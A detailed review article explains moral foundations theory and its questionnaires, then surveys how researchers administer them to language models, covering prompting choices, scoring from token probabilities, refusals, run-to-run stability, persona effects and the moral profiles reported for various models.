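# Moral Foundations Questionnaires Applied to Language Models: Five-Foundation Scores and the Revised MFQ-2

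## Moral foundations theory and the original questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a survey psychologists use to describe what a person treats as morally important. The respondent rates thirty short statements, and the ratings add up to five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers also give the survey to large language models and treat the scores as the model's moral profile. In 2023, some of the survey's developers published a 36-item revision, the MFQ-2, which replaces the fairness score with separate scores for equality and proportionality, so psychologists now call the original version the MFQ-1 (many papers write MFQ-30).

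Psychologists wrote both versions of the questionnaire for people, with a particular theory of human morality in mind. To interpret a model's score of 4.2 on care, a reader needs to know what "care" means in that theory, which six statements the score is computed from, and how far it can be trusted even in people.

### Where the five foundations come from

According to moral foundations theory, human moral judgment rests on several distinct kinds of intuition, which exist everywhere but which cultures and individuals weight differently. The theory was a response to earlier accounts that based morality on only one or two concerns. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the late 1960s, thought that morality came down to justice, and Carol Gilligan added care. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) retell this history in *Moral Foundations Theory* and ask what psychologists should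 make of cultures whose most advanced moral thinkers value groups, traditions and gods.

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, based their own list on five works by other scholars (two on what all human societies share, two on how cultures vary, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates). They wrote down the social situations that each author described people or chimpanzees as approving or disapproving of, and counted how many of the five works mentioned each situation. All five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. Haidt and Joseph added purity as a fourth, because of research on disgust and because many traditional moral codes regulate food, sex, washing and the handling of corpses. Loyalty to one's own group appears only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth, although later papers credit the 2004 essay with all five. The list was open to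 change from the start, and in 2013 Graham and colleagues wrote that they did not expect it to survive the next several years unchanged.

They were firmer about the four claims behind the list, and said that psychologists should abandon the theory if any one of them proved false. The first is that the mind has a "first draft" of morality, organized before any experience. The second is that growing up in a particular culture edits that draft. For example, a girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and gods develops quick, detailed reactions to rank, while a girl in a secular American household may hardly develop them. The third is that moral judgments mostly arrive as intuitions, or sudden feelings of approval or disapproval, and that reasoning comes afterwards, often to defend them. The fourth is that there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several different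 social problems. The theorists compare the foundations to taste receptors, which come in the same five kinds in everyone even though cuisines differ enormously.

| Foundation | Problem it may have evolved to solve | Example of a violation | MFQ-1 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | Kicking a dog in the head | 1, 7, 12, 17, 23, 28 |
| Fairness | Gaining from cooperation without being cheated | Cheating on a test | 2, 8, 13, 18, 24, 29 |
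| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together against rivals | Renouncing one's citizenship for money | 3, 9, 14, 19, 25, 30 |
| Authority | Getting along within a hierarchy | Disobeying a commanding officer | 4, 10, 15, 20, 26, 31 |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Eating one's dead pet dog | 5, 11, 16, 21, 27, 32 |

The foundations' names vary between papers. Care also appears as harm/care, loyalty as ingroup, and purity as sanctity. The theory's developers stress that it is descriptive and maps what people moralize without ranking the results. Under the theory, a score of 5 on purity or care is no better than a 2.

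Haidt later suggested a sixth foundation, liberty, which concerns resentment of domination. Neither the MFQ-1 nor the MFQ-2 scores it, so researchers who want a liberty score have to write extra items. The survey in *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* had nine liberty items, six on economic freedom and three on lifestyle freedom.

### Individualizing and binding foundations

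The theory is best known for its application to American politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) divided the five foundations into two groups. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, protect individual people. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and purity, hold groups together by tying people to roles, duties and self-control. Graham and colleagues hypothesized that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly.

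In their first study, 1,613 volunteers on a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their own moral judgments. More conservative respondents gave lower average ratings to care and fairness, and higher ones to loyalty, authority and purity. But people across the political range rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not rate the other three as never relevant. A second study, of 2,212 people in the United States, found the same pattern in how much they agreed with moral statements.

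The third study only partly matched the prediction. It asked 8,193 people how much money they would need to do various unpleasant things, such as kicking a dog or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives asked for more to violate the binding foundations. But with age, gender, education and religious attendance controlled for, they also asked for very slightly more to violate care and fairness, contrary to the prediction (standardized coefficients of .06 and .07, compared with .42 for loyalty). The binding half of the American finding therefore seems more robust than the individualizing half. This fits later replications, in which liberals score only slightly higher on care and fairness, according to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023).

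Graham and colleagues also warned against equating the two groups of foundations with left and right everywhere. Socialist movements have put the group above the individual, and libertarians, who often count as right-wing, prize individual liberty. A profile with high scores on care and fairness and low scores on the other three foundations resembles that of an American liberal, but whoever produced it would not necessarily vote for the left in Poland or India.

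### The items and the scoring

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented the MFQ-1 and the evidence for it. Researchers use the form from July 2008. The self-scoring version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) includes a grid so anyone can work out a profile by hand.

In Part 1, respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of the care items is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In Part 2, they rate their agreement with a list of opinions, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the purity items is "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each part has 16 items, one of which only checks whether respondents are paying attention. These checks are whether someone was good at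 math (Part 1) and whether it is better to do good than to do bad (Part 2). That leaves 15 relevance items and 15 judgment items, three of each kind for every foundation.

Scoring care by hand takes a minute. Suppose a respondent gives these answers:

- 5 for whether someone suffered emotionally (item 1)
- 4 for whether someone looked after a weak or vulnerable person (item 7)
- 5 for cruelty (item 12)
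- 4 for compassion as the most crucial virtue (item 17)
- 4 for hurting a defenseless animal as one of the worst things a person could do (item 23)
- 1 for the statement that killing a human being can never be right (item 28)

The sum is 23 out of a possible 30. Many papers divide by six and report the average instead, here 3.83 on the 0-to-5 scale, so a reader comparing papers has to check which figure each one uses. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care (about 3.4 on the 0-to-5 scale), 20.5 for fairness (3.4), 16.0 for loyalty (2.7), 16.5 for authority (2.8) and 12.6 for purity (2.1).

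The imaginary respondent is therefore a little above average on care, and would have reached 27 by agreeing strongly with the last item. The respondent probably lost those four points because of a view about war or self-defense, not a lack of compassion. Other columns have similar oddities. Two of the fairness items lean toward equality, one about people being treated differently and the other about rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. But another is about whether someone "acted unfairly", and a person who thinks rewards should follow effort can give that a 5 as readily as a person who wants equal shares. The MFQ-2 splits fairness to measure these two views separately.

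The questionnaire's format is another limit, because the theory is about fast intuitions but respondents answer by reflecting on themselves. In their 2009 paper, Graham and colleagues conceded that relevance ratings do not necessarily show how people actually judge, and called them "self-theories about moral judgment". The Moral Foundations Vignettes come closer to measuring actual judgments. Respondents read 132 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl telling a boy that his older brother is much more attractive than he is, and rate how wrong the behavior is. Each scene is meant to violate only one foundation, and the set includes scenes for liberty.

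### Reliability, validity and invariance

Adding six answers together makes sense only if the six have something in common. Internal consistency is the degree to which they do: people who answer high on one item of a scale should tend to answer high on the rest. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items and variance is the spread of answers across respondents. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they all spread equally and rise and fall in perfect step, alpha is 1. By convention researchers want at least .70. The figures that *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* gives for the MFQ-1 are .69 for care, .65 for fairness, .71 for loyalty, .74 for authority and .84 for purity,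 so two of the five fall just short. Atari and colleagues add that consistency is lower in more diverse or representative samples, and that care and fairness do especially badly in most populations that are less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, like the people whom most psychology has studied). Alpha depends on who answers as well as on the items, and a good value among American volunteers is no guarantee for anyone else.

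Consistency within each scale does not show how many scales there should be. To work that out, psychologists look for factors, which are hidden quantities that would explain why certain answers go together. If answers about betrayal, patriotism and team spirit rise and fall together across respondents, for example, one underlying factor, loyalty, may account for it. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then measures how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. On the MFQ-1, five factors fit better than two (individualizing and binding) or one, but still fit poorly by the usual standards. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used samples totaling 11,496 people and got an acceptable fit only after rearranging the binding items. Their model kept care and fairness intact,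 but split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country and separated purity from sanctity, for seven foundations in all.

A score has convergent validity when it correlates with other measures of the same or closely related things. The MFQ-1 has a fair record on this. In the studies that Atari and colleagues review, care scores rise with empathy, fairness scores with concern for social justice, loyalty scores with worry about national security, authority scores with respect for tradition, and purity scores with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. Most of these other measures are also questionnaires, so the agreement is partly between two self-descriptions.

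None of this licenses a comparison between groups. That takes measurement invariance, the property that items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in different groups. Suppose that a person's expected answer to an item follows a straight line:

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait.

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. Researchers test for invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too, which allows researchers to compare how a foundation relates to, say, age or religion in two countries. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well, which is required for comparing the groups' averages.

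A hypothetical example with two equally loyal countries, A and B, shows why the intercepts matter. People in both have a loyalty trait level of 2, and the MFQ-1 loyalty item about pride in one's country's history has a loading of 0.8 in both. But schools in B teach the country's past as a warning, so the item's intercept is 0.5 there and 2.0 in A. The expected answers are therefore 3.6 in A and 2.1 in B. If the other five loyalty items average 3.0 in both countries, the loyalty score is 3.10 in A and 2.85 in B. A reader comparing these scores would conclude that people in A are more loyal, but the whole gap comes from how schools teach history. The error is a quarter of a point with one faulty item, and it grows if several items shift in the same direction. Tests across countries have found that the MFQ-1 lacks the invariance needed for such comparisons, which was one reason for the revision.

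The same difficulty is greater when comparing a language model with a human sample. The model has no country whose history it could be proud of, and its answer to that item may depend on something very different from what influences a person's answer. The model and the human sample could then both average 2.8 by coincidence.

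## How the questionnaire is given to a language model

A person taking the MFQ-1 reads the instructions once and circles a number for each item, such as the purity item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." To give the questionnaire to a language model, researchers have to turn each item into a prompt, convert the reply into a number, and decide what to do when the reply contains no number. Published studies differ at each of these steps, and some of the differences change the scores considerably.

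### Writing the prompt

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave this item to 15 models. Their prompt asks how much the model agrees with the statement, lists the six points of the scale, and tells the model to start with a number and then give its reasons. The relevance items have a separate template. The MFQ-2 has a single answer format, so one template is enough. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), the prompt asks how well each statement describes the model or its opinions, from 1 to 5, and allows only a number in reply.

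Models write from left to right, so a rating at the start of a reply cannot depend on the reasons that come after it. Those reasons may explain the rating, or they may only sound as if they do. (Models that work through a question in separate text before replying are an exception.)

Text before the item can also affect the answer. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed the early models GPT-3 and PaLM a sample item with a rating filled in. They varied that rating from run to run because a sample rating of 4, for example, might pull the answers toward 4. Other prompts open with a persona, such as a political conservative, or ask how the average person in some country would answer. If the prompt assigns no persona, the result is the model's default profile.

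Researchers also choose whether to send the items one at a time or all together. Costa and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues, and Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, all sent them one at a time so that earlier items could not influence later ones. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tried both methods on six small models. When they sent the items together, only Gemma 4 gave readable answers with both the normal scale (27 of the 32 items) and the reversed scale (19 items). The three Qwen models gave no readable answers.

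Separate prompts are therefore more practical, but they make the task different from the one people do. A person who has just called obedience a virtue may rate the next item consistently with that answer, but a model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers. Andersen and Dichas point out that researchers also cannot use separate answers to check whether the items correlate for a model as they do for people.

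### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get a number is to let the model write its reply and have a short program pick out the digit. The alternative is to read the probabilities behind the reply. A language model writes in small pieces of text, or tokens, and before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers take the scores z₀ to z₅ of the six digits and convert them into probabilities:

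pₙ = exp(zₙ / T) / [exp(z₀ / T) + … + exp(z₅ / T)].

T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a low temperature the model nearly always outputs the most likely token, and at a high temperature it outputs unlikely tokens more often. The item's score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that at T = 1 a model answers "3" to the chastity item with probability 0.2, "4" with probability 0.7 and "5" with probability 0.1. The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.9. At T = 0.1, the temperature that Costa and colleagues used, the probability of a "3" falls to about four in a million. The model writes "4" practically every time, so the score is 4.0 and the written replies don't show the probabilities that the other answers had at T = 1.

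Reading token probabilities saves money because one request replaces many, but not every company provides them. OpenAI's service returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so a digit may be missing from the list. Costa and colleagues gave missing digits the lowest probability on the list and found that this hardly affected their results. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, averaged over the three most likely tokens, but could do so only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

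The next token is also not always an answer. One of the Norwegian models that Andersen and Dichas tested, NorMistral-7B, gave almost all the probability to "1" until they ended the prompt with "Svar:" ("Answer:"). When they tried four such endings on two models, the scores changed, but the ranking of the five foundations stayed broadly the same. Jung and colleagues preferred written answers, citing earlier research in which these were more reliable than first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

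### Refusals and other unusable replies

Some replies contain no rating. Jung and colleagues, who gave the MFQ-1 to 17 models along with questionnaires on sexism and racism, added strict instructions about the answer format to reduce refusals. Costa and colleagues resent failed requests. Several of their models never failed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 1,924 times in a benchmark of 30,000 requests per model. Most of the failures were replies that opened with something like "As a…" before giving a number. When repeated attempts produced no rating for a persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results, so the models in their ranking were not all tested on exactly the same personas.

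Dropping single items is riskier. The imaginary respondent in the previous section scored 3.83 on care, with a 1 for the statement that killing a human being can never be right. If a model gave the same ratings but refused that item, the average of the other five would be 4.40, and the refusal would make the model look more caring.

A model can also reply with a valid number that is meaningless. Andersen and Dichas scored the questionnaire's two attention checks, which most researchers leave out, and required each model to pass them at least as reliably as Norwegian respondents did (92.2%). Three of the six models failed. Their answers hardly depended on the items and stayed near the middle of the scale, which kept their profiles close to the Norwegian averages. Without the attention checks, a reader could easily have mistaken them for the most human-like of the six.

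Another model, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99% on the normal scale and about 30% on the reversed one. When the prompt told it to answer as an adult Norwegian on a survey panel, its probability of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98%. Without this persona, the model's answers on the reversed scale barely depended on what the digits meant, so the persona did more than shift its scores.

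### From repeated runs to foundation scores

A model's written answers are partly random, so researchers usually ask each question several times. Jung and colleagues did five runs, and Costa and colleagues did ten. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) used 100 runs of the MFQ-2 per language for each of four models. Keeping only the most common answer can hide how divided the answers were. If a model answers the chastity item with a 4 in 26 runs and a 2 in 24, the most common answer is 4 but the average is 3.04.

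The last step is to average the items for each foundation, as for people. Scores from versions with different response scales can't be compared directly. The Norwegian version runs from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, so the same answers give six-item sums that are six points higher than on the original. The Norwegian respondents' average sum of 26.7 for care is therefore equivalent to 20.7 on the original form, close to the 20.2 of politically moderate Americans.

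### MoralBench

In *MoralBench*, a benchmark that includes an adaptation of the MFQ-1, the scores no longer mean what the foundation names suggest. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBench*, replaced the rating scale with two simpler tasks. In one task, the model answers each statement with "Agree" or "Disagree", and the points come from earlier human data. If people on average rated the statement H on the 0-to-5 scale, the model gets

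H points for agreeing, or 5 − H points for disagreeing.

A model gets more points for siding with the average respondent, so its purity score is not comparable with one from the ordinary questionnaire. For example, people gave an average of 3.23 to the statement that one should not do disgusting things even if they harm nobody, and 2.15 to the statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. A model that agrees with both gets 3.23 + 2.15 = 5.38 points. A model that agrees with the first but rejects the second gets 3.23 + 2.85 = 6.08, a higher purity score even though it endorses purity less.

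The totals are also hard to interpret. A model that answered by tossing a coin would average 2.5 points per statement, because H and 5 − H average 2.5, or 75 points over 30 statements. All five models scored lower, from 49.9 for Gemma 1.1 to 56.6 for GPT-4 and 58.5 for Llama 2. This is probably because Ji and colleagues divided the statements between the two tasks, but they do not report how many went into each, so readers cannot tell whether 58.5 is better than chance.

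In the other task, the model picks the more moral of two statements and gets a point if people had rated that statement higher. GPT-3.5 scored highest with 12.4 points, and Llama 2, which ranked first on agreement, scored lowest with 8.0. Ji and colleagues conclude that models can do well on agreement without deeply understanding the statements.

That may be so, but the tasks also require different things of the model. Choosing between two options introduces its own error, since models often favor an option because of its position. For this reason, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), in which models choose the worse of two vignettes, presents every pair in both orders. Ji and colleagues do not mention doing this.

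### What the spread of scores means

Suppose a researcher gives the MFQ-1 to a model 100 times and gets an average care score of 4.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. A second model averages 4.05 over 100 runs, with the same standard deviation. An ordinary significance test divides the difference by its standard error,

√(0.10² / 100 + 0.10² / 100) ≈ 0.014,

and gets about 3.5, which counts as highly significant.

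People's scores are much more spread out. Among the 1,282 Norwegians whom Andersen and Dichas used for comparison, the standard deviation for care was 0.70 on the same per-item scale. If two groups of 100 such people averaged 4.10 and 4.05, the difference would be only about half its standard error of about 0.099, which is no evidence that the groups differ.

The formula is the same in both cases, but 100 people are a sample from a population, while 100 runs are repeated draws from one respondent. More runs make that respondent's average more precise, and with enough of them almost any difference between two models would become significant. The significant result therefore shows only that the two models' averages differ under this exact prompt. It does not show whether they would still differ if the researcher reworded the instruction or reversed the scale. The spread between runs also depends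 partly on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. Ji and colleagues set it to 0.7, partly because a model tends to repeat itself if the temperature is too low.

Psychologists have not settled what counts as a proper sample of "model respondents". Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual. They left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis, the standard checks on human questionnaires, because both need meaningful variation between individuals. Other researchers give one model many personas and treat those as the sample, but the results may then depend on which personas they choose.

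Error bars in this literature should be checked before they are relied on. Costa and colleagues report a default fairness score of 3.00 ± 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and describe the 1.00 as a standard error across repeated runs. Ten runs on a 0-to-5 scale cannot produce a standard error above about 0.83. The figure more likely reflects differences between the six fairness items. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3, 0 and 0 would give exactly 3.00 ± 1.00. If so, the error bar measures how much the ratings vary between items, and a reader cannot use it to judge whether repeating the test would give the same score.

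### How stable the answers are

Jung and colleagues tested the stability of the MFQ-1 by counting how many answers stayed the same after a change that should not matter. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least 75% of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Most models fell well short of full consistency, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did particularly badly on all three questionnaires. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate, which seems generous given how much the scores depend on the order of the answer options.

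Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's five scores lay from the average Norwegian's, using a squared distance that accounts for how much people vary on each foundation. Reversing the scale roughly halved this distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B, although both models passed the attention checks in both directions. Andersen and Dichas reported the midpoint of the two results, and acknowledged that it would be the wrong center if the bias were stronger in one direction.

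The best-known warning about stability comes from a study that used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment instead of the MFQ. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who dies. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) presented the same dilemmas in 16 formats, changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", swapping the order, or altering the punctuation.

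Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four models in this test, made the same choice across all 16 formats in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%, and Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in none or almost none. When Oh and Demberg swapped the contents of the two cases, Mistral 7B changed its choice 78% of the time, because it mostly chose the same label regardless of which case the label referred to.

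A habit like this can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study by Takemoto had distributed the options unevenly. For example, saving the larger group was "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that always chose "Case 1" would seem to favor saving more lives. Oh and Demberg also ran an easy version with a choice between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B got over 99% right on average with the "Case" labels, so it could follow the format, and its inconsistency on the dilemmas had some other cause.

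It is uncertain how much of this applies to the MFQ. A dilemma forces a choice between two bad outcomes, and a model without a clear preference has little basis for choosing except the labels. On a rating scale, it can answer 3. The models tested were also older and mostly small. But *MoralBench*'s paired task has the same form as the dilemmas, and the reversed-scale results show that rating scales have a similar problem.

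### Robustness and susceptibility under role-play

Costa and colleagues separately measured how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same question with the same persona, and how much they vary between personas. They used 100 short persona descriptions, such as a deeply religious family member and an iOS developer who loathes excessive typecasting, and asked each of the 15 models every item ten times per persona. The study first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from its May 2026 revision.

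For persona p and question q, let σ(p,q) be the standard deviation of the ratings over repeated runs, and μ(p,q) their average. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / σ̄,

where σ̄ is the average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions. For moral susceptibility, they take the standard deviation of μ(p,q) across personas for each question, τ(q), and average it over the questions:

S = (1 / 30) × Σ τ(q).

In a hypothetical example with two personas and only the chastity item, a model playing the religious family member answers 4 in all ten runs. Playing the developer, it answers 1 five times and 2 five times. The standard deviations over runs are 0 and 0.53, so σ̄ is 0.26 and R is 3.8. The persona averages are 4 and 1.5, so S is 1.25.

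The table lists the models in each row from smaller to larger, except DeepSeek's, which are successive versions.

| Family | Models | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0, 107.7 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash Lite, 2.5 Flash | 27.7, 10.0 | 0.81, 1.04 |
| GPT | 4.1 Nano, 4.1 Mini, 4.1 | 12.3, 11.3, 14.5 | 0.72, 0.83, 0.82 |
| GPT | 4o Mini, 4o | 12.9, 9.8 | 0.66, 0.79 |
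| Llama | 4 Scout, 4 Maverick | 4.6, 4.4 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.1 | 3.3, 4.1 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Grok | 4 Fast, 4 | 3.3, 3.3 | 0.92, 0.77 |

Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (log R), which has no consistent relationship with model size. Susceptibility varies much less. Its highest value is only 1.6 times its lowest, and the differences between families are not statistically significant. Larger models tend to be slightly more susceptible, but this trend is also not significant, and it is reversed for Grok. Robustness and susceptibility are uncorrelated across the 15 models (r = −0.03).

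The factor of 33 between the most and least robust models looks very large partly because R is a reciprocal. In rating points, a typical answer varies between runs by about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for Grok 4. Even for Grok 4, changing the persona shifts the answer more (0.77) than repeating the question does. R also depends on the temperature and goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero, so R values from studies that used different temperatures are not comparable.

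Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which companies shape a model's behavior after it has learned from text, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the text itself. This is plausible but only weakly supported, because companies differ in many ways besides post-training and most families here contain just two models. R is also a narrower measure than the word "robustness" suggests. A model could have a very high R because it gave the same answer all ten times, yet answer differently if the scale were reversed.

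### What a sound protocol needs

In a good protocol, the researcher first records the exact model version, temperature and prompt, including any persona. Each item, including the two attention checks, goes into a fresh conversation. The researcher runs the response scale in both directions and uses several wordings of the instruction, as Oh and Demberg recommend for difficult tasks in general. If the company provides token probabilities, they can replace repeated runs but are worth checking against written answers. The results should give the number of unusable replies for each item, because a total doesn't show whether they are all in one foundation.

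The researcher should then compute a separate foundation score for every combination of wording and scale direction, and report the range of these scores as the main error bar. A difference between two models' care scores deserves attention when it appears under all or nearly all of the prompts, whatever the p-value from repeated runs. With 32 items, two scale directions, five wordings and ten repeats, the procedure takes only 3,200 requests per model, about a tenth of what Costa and colleagues sent.

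## What models score on the five original foundations

Researchers have been publishing moral profiles of language models since 2022, and the profiles conflict most on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Models score higher than people on these foundations in some studies and lower in others. Readers often take these scores as a sign of a model's politics, so the same kind of model can look conservative in one paper and liberal in another.

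### Early models and their nearest human groups

In 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave the questionnaire and other moral inventories to the model Delphi. Delphi's developers had trained it to make commonsense moral judgments, so its answers could not show what a model learns from ordinary text alone. A year later, Abdulhai and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. They used four versions of GPT-3, the small Babbage and Curie and the much larger DaVinci2 and DaVinci3.

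For comparison they used 1,613 volunteers from a research website, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students. Each sample contained people who called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative. The distance between a model and a human group was the sum of the differences on the five foundations, ignoring their signs:

D = Σ |model's score − group's average score|.

The table gives the nearest political group in each sample, with the distance.

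| Model | Website volunteers | American students | Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | Conservative, 3.23 | Conservative, 2.60 | Conservative, 3.30 |
| Curie | Conservative, 4.77 | Moderate, 3.75 | Conservative, 3.50 |
| DaVinci2 | Conservative, 1.23 | Conservative, 2.57 | Conservative, 2.57 |
| DaVinci3 | Conservative, 2.77 | Moderate, 2.62 | Moderate, 1.82 |
| PaLM | Moderate, 2.75 | Moderate, 1.53 | Conservative, 0.90 |

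The models' scores are closest to those of conservatives in ten of the fifteen comparisons, and to those of liberals in none. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training text may have had a slight conservative bias or included completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. Some of the margins are tiny, though. PaLM's distance from Korean moderates is 0.93, almost the same as its distance from Korean conservatives. The comparison with the website volunteers is also rough, because they rated only 15 relevance items, while the models answered all 30 items.

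A model might also score close to conservatives because it hardly distinguishes between the items. Its scores would then be fairly even across the five foundations, as American conservatives' scores are. Suppose, using invented figures that follow the American pattern, that liberals average 3.8, 3.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and conservatives average 3.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8. A model that answers 3 to everything would count as strongly conservative, because it differs from the liberal averages by a total of 5.1 points and from the conservative averages by only 0.6.

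DaVinci2 scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority, but with smaller gaps between the foundations than human liberals have. Its profile stayed fairly stable when Abdulhai and colleagues put 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questions. Its fairness and loyalty scores barely moved, although care and authority varied more. PaLM's profile was even more stable. But a stable profile can still be flat, with similar scores on every foundation, so this result does not settle why the early models resembled conservatives.

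Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of model. They tested models related to BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyzes text instead of writing it. The versions they used estimate whether one sentence follows from another. For each questionnaire item, they combined the probabilities of all the response options into a score. They left out ChatGPT and the GPT models, partly because those models' answers vary randomly and depend on the order of the examples in a prompt.

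Across the models, scores for loyalty, authority and purity were higher than among politically moderate Americans. Pellert and colleagues published the scores as a chart without exact values, so the gaps are hard to compare with those in other studies. A model that gave each of the six options the same probability would score 2.5 on every foundation. That is above the moderates' 2.1 for purity but below their 2.7 for loyalty and 2.8 for authority, so indecision alone cannot explain the higher loyalty and authority scores. A general tendency to give high ratings is not an obvious explanation either, since most of these models gave low ratings on a separate questionnaire about personal values. The models may well have learned something conservative from their training text, but we would need their answers to individual items to be confident of that.

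### Default profiles of chat models

Today's chat models are further trained to be helpful and inoffensive. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested three such models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek's chat model) at two temperatures each, along with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safeguards.

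The four models were tested with a forerunner of the MFQ-1, the set of moral statements from the second study in Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 paper. One care statement is about being outraged at seeing a mother slap her child. The human answers used for comparison came from the same study, which included 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. With no political instruction in the prompt, the models together scored higher than both groups on every foundation.

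| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.65 |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models do not lean consistently toward either side. They suspect that the high scores come from the models' tendency to agree with statements, or from the wording of the prompt.

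The models' average scores follow nearly the same pattern across the five foundations as an American conservative's, but are about 0.7 points higher on each. In the paper's table, the gaps between the models' scores and conservatives' scores average 0.70. After subtracting that average from each gap, the largest remaining gap is 0.27, for fairness. The same calculation for liberals leaves gaps of up to 0.81.

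Comparing shapes also avoids a problem with the scale. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 6, but the prompt they print asks for answers from 0 to 5. If they did not align the two, every gap in the table is off by one point, though the shape would stay the same.

These results are still not enough to call the models conservative. A model that agrees with most statements gets high, similar scores on all five foundations, and that similarity makes conservatives the closer match. The settings may also have contributed. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0 for half of GPT-4o mini's settings, and at that temperature random answers can pull every foundation's score toward the middle of the scale. Averaging the four models also hides differences between them, which the study was not designed to measure.

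Peter Kirgis got nearly the opposite result in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). He tested 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with the Moral Foundations Vignettes instead of a questionnaire. The models rated 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He asked for each rating ten times, except where he could read token probabilities. The human ratings came from a nationally representative sample of American adults.

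The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the human sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were generally closer to the human averages. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human averages.

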